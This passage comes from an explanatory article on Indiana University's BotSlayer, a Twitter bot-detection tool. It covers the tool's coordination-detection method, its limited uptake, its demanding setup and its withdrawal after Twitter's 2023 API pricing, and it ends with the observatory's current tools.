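According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives in the 2020 election*, the Post's reporter contacted the observatory about accounts that were posting identical political content, and the observatory then analysed the tweets and mapped the activity. The note mentions BotSlayer only as one of the observatory's tools. The case therefore counts as neither a find nor a miss for BotSlayer, since nobody has said whether a BotSlayer system was tracking the right topic.

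It does show why a perfect bot detector would not have been enough, since accounts that people run by hand should get low scores.

Yang and colleagues knew about this limitation when they built BotometerLite. They left one labelled dataset out of their main experiment because its bots stood out by acting together, which scoring accounts one at a time can't reveal. Pacheco and colleagues found that most coordinated accounts looked human in two datasets, and the scores in at least one of them came from BotometerLite.

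Their alternative was to compare accounts with one another. In the Hong Kong study, BotSlayer only collected the tweets, and the researchers then looked for accounts that kept posting the same pictures. They reduced each picture to a summary of its colours, so that slightly cropped or brightened copies could still match. After dropping accounts with too few pictures, they measured the overlap between each pair:

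overlap = pictures that both accounts posted / different pictures that either account posted

If two accounts each posted ten pictures and had eight in common, the overlap would be 8/12, or about 0.67. The researchers kept only the top 1% of connections and found three groups with 315 accounts in total, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

This approach has its own false positives. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news websites can lead strangers to post identical messages, so matching text doesn't prove coordination. In the Phoenix case, the Post's reporting that the teenagers were being paid ruled out an innocent explanation.

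Even a correct match can be hard to interpret. In tweets from one day before the 2018 midterms, the largest group the researchers found had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump for its users when someone died from gun violence. The posting was automated and coordinated, but real supporters of gun control may have owned the accounts.

Yang and colleagues note that comparing accounts is also slow, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 accounts and almost 5 billion among 100,000. The coordination measure in version 1.3 may have helped BotSlayer catch campaigns like the one in Phoenix, but the ranking that the two papers describe used bot scores as its main sign of manipulation.

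## Who used BotSlayer and how it came to be withdrawn

Hundreds of people installed BotSlayer in its first year or so, but few seem to have published anything they found with it. Soon after the launch, over 120 organisations had "shown interest" in the software, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *IU develops new services to rid of false information on Twitter* (2019). Hui and colleagues give the only count of installations in their conference paper: "Almost 300 users world-wide have installed BotSlayer". They included journalists, academic researchers and civil society organisations. The paper mentions the death of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, so the count dates from between late October 2019 and the paper's publication in 2020. By October 2020, the university counted more than 500 beta testers.

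The number of users may not have grown as much as these figures suggest. The installation guide reproduced in *Botometer* describes the software as "Currently in Beta-Testing" and asks everyone who wants it to submit a form. A beta tester could therefore have been anyone who signed up, even someone who never got the program running.

The number of installations doesn't measure use either, since someone could install BotSlayer, look at the dashboard once and shut the server down. The program sent usage data back to the laboratory, so its makers could probably have counted the installations that were still collecting tweets, but neither of their papers gives that number.

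### The New York Times, CNN and the Associated Press

Dorfman wrote in *IU Researchers Develop BotSlayer*, an article in the local magazine Bloom, that several newsrooms were already using the tool, including those of CNN, the Associated Press and The New York Times.

The university's launch release makes a weaker claim, naming the same three organisations only among those whose feedback on the observatory's earlier tools helped shape BotSlayer. The Indiana Daily Student listed the Associated Press and the Times among organisations that had shown interest. The makers wrote in The Conversation's *You can join the effort to expose Twitter bots* that "several news, political and civic organizations have tested BotSlayer", without naming any.

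Some newsrooms therefore tried the tool, and the Times, the Associated Press and CNN may have been among them. Dorfman interviewed Filippo Menczer, the observatory's director, who would have known. But none of these articles quotes anyone from the three organisations or mentions a story that they reported with BotSlayer. The evidence shows only that the Times and the Associated Press were interested in BotSlayer and that CNN gave feedback on the earlier tools.

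### Little published work

A limited search for journalism or research that names BotSlayer as its method found one study, by Pacheco and colleagues, on the Hong Kong protests. BotSlayer's makers co-wrote the study, and the researchers used the tool only to collect the tweets. They analysed 31,772 tweets with images.

Others may have used BotSlayer without saying so publicly. Reporters often leave their tools out of a story, and a political campaign or company that found bots attacking it might report them only to Twitter. Still, with several hundred users, one might expect a few more public mentions.

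Journalists may have had easier options. The *Twitter Bot Detection Toolkit*, a guide for reporters by the free-expression organisation PEN America, gives step-by-step instructions for the university's Botometer and Hoaxy, and for Bot Sentinel, which was developed elsewhere, but doesn't mention BotSlayer. All three tools were websites that required only an ordinary Twitter account.

Bot Sentinel had some of the same features as BotSlayer. It rated accounts from "Normal" to "Problematic" and listed the hashtags, links and two-word phrases tweeted most by accounts it classified as inauthentic, either overall or in the past hour. Unlike BotSlayer, it didn't let users set up their own searches and collect every matching tweet. The reporter investigating #OpenHighStreet would have needed that feature, though a reporter on a national story might not have.

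### What running it demanded

The launch release was optimistic in saying that users could install BotSlayer "in a few clicks, and at no cost". The guide's instructions for Amazon, which it calls the easiest route, have 13 steps. A reporter had to open an Amazon account with a credit card, switch the region to Ohio, paste in a secret code to find the right software, open two network ports and create a security key. If the server restarted, the dashboard moved to a new web address unless the reporter paid for a fixed one.

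The reporter also needed a Twitter developer account to get the access keys. Anyone who wanted alerts had to change the account's permissions and generate new keys.

The free server, which was likely to crash on busy topics, also had at most 30 GB of storage, less than a third of what the observatory recommended. A newsroom could pay for a larger server, but it had to know in advance that its topic would get busy. A data journalist would have had little trouble with this, but for the "people without technical backgrounds" whom the makers also had in mind, it was a lot of work before they saw any hashtags.

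For the 2020 presidential election, the observatory made a version with the settings already filled in. Less than a month before the vote, the Indiana Daily Student reported that it tracked election-related hashtags, tweets and users. Users no longer had to choose search terms, which was one of the harder parts of the job because too short a list would miss campaigns and too long a list could interrupt the collection. It's unclear from the article whether they still had to install the tool on their own server and supply their own Twitter keys. If they did, most of the steps above remained.

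Menczer also told the newspaper that outsiders had reason to watch the election because Twitter had more trouble finding bot campaigns created inside the United States than Russian and ISIS-affiliated ones, which it could automatically detect and ban.

### Twitter ends free access

BotSlayer could not work without Twitter's API. On 2 February 2023, Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, announced that in a week it would "no longer support free access to the Twitter API", as Poynter (2023) reported. On 13 February, it postponed the change by "a few days", citing "an immense amount of enthusiasm". Researchers, developers and fact-checkers were mostly outraged.

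*Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Musk's stated aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators", much the same problem that BotSlayer addressed. The argument for charging is that running thousands of bots becomes expensive if each one needs paid access. Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories disagreed, telling Poynter that spammers would pay because they earn money from spam, while hobbyists with harmless bots would leave.

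The plan that Twitter eventually adopted did little to support Musk's argument. It kept a free level of access that could post tweets but not read them, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). Bots could still post for free, but anyone running a program to detect them now had to pay to read tweets.

Twitter announced the prices on 29 March. The Basic plan cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 tweets. Enterprise plans, the ones suitable for serious research, cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

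#OpenHighStreet had 400 tweets in four hours. At that rate, or 2,400 tweets a day, the reporter following it would use up the Basic allowance of 10,000 tweets in just over four days. A busy election search could have used it up in less than three minutes at 58 tweets a second, roughly the most that BotSlayer's free stream used to deliver. The cheapest Enterprise plan would have cost about 290 times as much as the larger Amazon server.

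Those prices were a particular problem for BotSlayer because each installation used its owner's keys to open its own live stream. The observatory could in principle pay once, or negotiate a discount, to serve everyone who used a website like Botometer, but every newsroom and civic group running BotSlayer would have had to buy its own plan.

X's rules are now another obstacle. According to its *Restricted use cases* page, "requiring your end users to register applications" in order to use a tool, which BotSlayer was designed to do, can lead to enforcement action. X's *High volume capacity* page lists delivery limits for live streams at two levels of access, Academic and Enterprise, and a local reporter is unlikely to have either.

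The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' access to data, protested against the change in an open letter on 3 April. Nieman Lab printed the letter, in which the coalition estimated that the change would jeopardise over 250 research projects and end at least 76 long-term efforts such as dashboards and software tools. Kai-Cheng Yang, who co-wrote both BotSlayer papers, signed it as a member of the committee helping affected researchers. Botometer and Hoaxy are among the tools the letter lists as at risk, but BotSlayer is not.

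Hoaxy had lost the data it needed and gone offline by the time The Hill published *A new Twitter policy cripples journalists’ efforts to halt disinformation*, an opinion article by Shannon Jankowski of PEN America. Botometer was expected to stop working within days. The observatory said it was "actively seeking solutions" but warned that any new versions might have "limited functionalities and quotas". Twitter had begun cutting off academics by the end of May, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023).

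### The code archive and the "Currently Unavailable" label

The Observatory on Social Media archived the code of BotSlayer's Community Edition on 25 August 2023, according to a notice on its code page. Archiving makes code read-only, so people can still copy it, but the owners no longer accept changes or bug reports. The observatory archived the code of BotSlayer's predecessor, BEV, on the same day, so it may have been tidying up its old Twitter projects.

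The end of the full version is harder to date because its code was never public. The Observatory on Social Media now lists BotSlayer as "Currently Unavailable" on a page of projects and tools "that are no longer available". The only other tool on the page is BotAmp, which compared bot activity in two sets of tweets. The page gives no reason or date for either withdrawal. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an independent directory, lists BotSlayer with only a note that it "has been put to rest".

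The observatory does not appear to have explained the withdrawal elsewhere, but the most likely cause is the API change. BotSlayer needed a live stream of tweets, free access to that stream ended in spring 2023, and the observatory archived the code a few months later. Hoaxy went offline for the same reason.

The dates are also consistent with a project already in decline. The observatory had for some time maintained the Community Edition less actively than the full version, and the PEN America guide covers BotAmp but not BotSlayer. If few people were still using BotSlayer, the new prices may have ended a tool that the team would soon have dropped anyway. But even an enthusiastic team could not have kept it free and useful under those terms.

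### What the observatory offers now

The Observatory on Social Media has since moved much of its work to other platforms. In October 2026, it introduced Botometer Blue, which gives bot scores to accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The tool calculates the scores from profile information, using a model like the one the observatory used on Twitter.

Botometer Blue also has a "slop score", which estimates how closely an account's recent posts resemble those of bots that write with AI. To develop the method, the researchers used large language models to impersonate real social media users. They then trained detectors on a mix of human and AI-written messages in several languages, which outperformed existing detectors that classify accounts by their posts. BotSlayer had no comparable score, because its bot scores did not take into account what accounts wrote.

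OSoMeNet does roughly what Hoaxy did for BotSlayer users. It maps how posts spread on Bluesky, Mastodon, TikTok and, since October, Threads, and it also covers the Observatory on Social Media's archive of older data. For Twitter, Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* describes Botometer X, a database of archived bot scores that can also calculate new ones from data users supply. The observatory's *Open Source* page lists a Python library for detecting coordinated campaigns.

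| What BotSlayer did on Twitter | Closest current tool from the observatory |
|---|---|
| Collected tweets on a chosen topic as people posted them | None announced |
| Scored the accounts posting them | Botometer Blue on Bluesky; Botometer X for archived Twitter scores |
| Mapped how an item spread | OSoMeNet on four platforms |
| Reported coordination between accounts (from version 1.3) | The Python library, for people who can program |
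| Ranked hashtags, links and phrases by suspicion | None announced |
| Sent alerts (from version 1.3) | None announced |

None of these tools ranks suspicious content in real time. If the shopkeeper moved the campaign to Bluesky, the reporter could map the hashtag in OSoMeNet and check the busiest accounts in Botometer Blue, but would first have to notice the hashtag, which BotSlayer was meant to detect.

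Building a replacement would be difficult for reasons that go beyond Twitter. In the opening letter of the Observatory on Social Media's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), executive director Caitlin Watkins writes that data is getting harder for researchers to obtain, that funding is a struggle and that some people have targeted researchers because of their work. OSoMeNet's maps of Threads, for example, are sparse and leave out reposts and replies because of limits in the platform's API. They would not show the shopkeeper's fifty accounts reposting one another.
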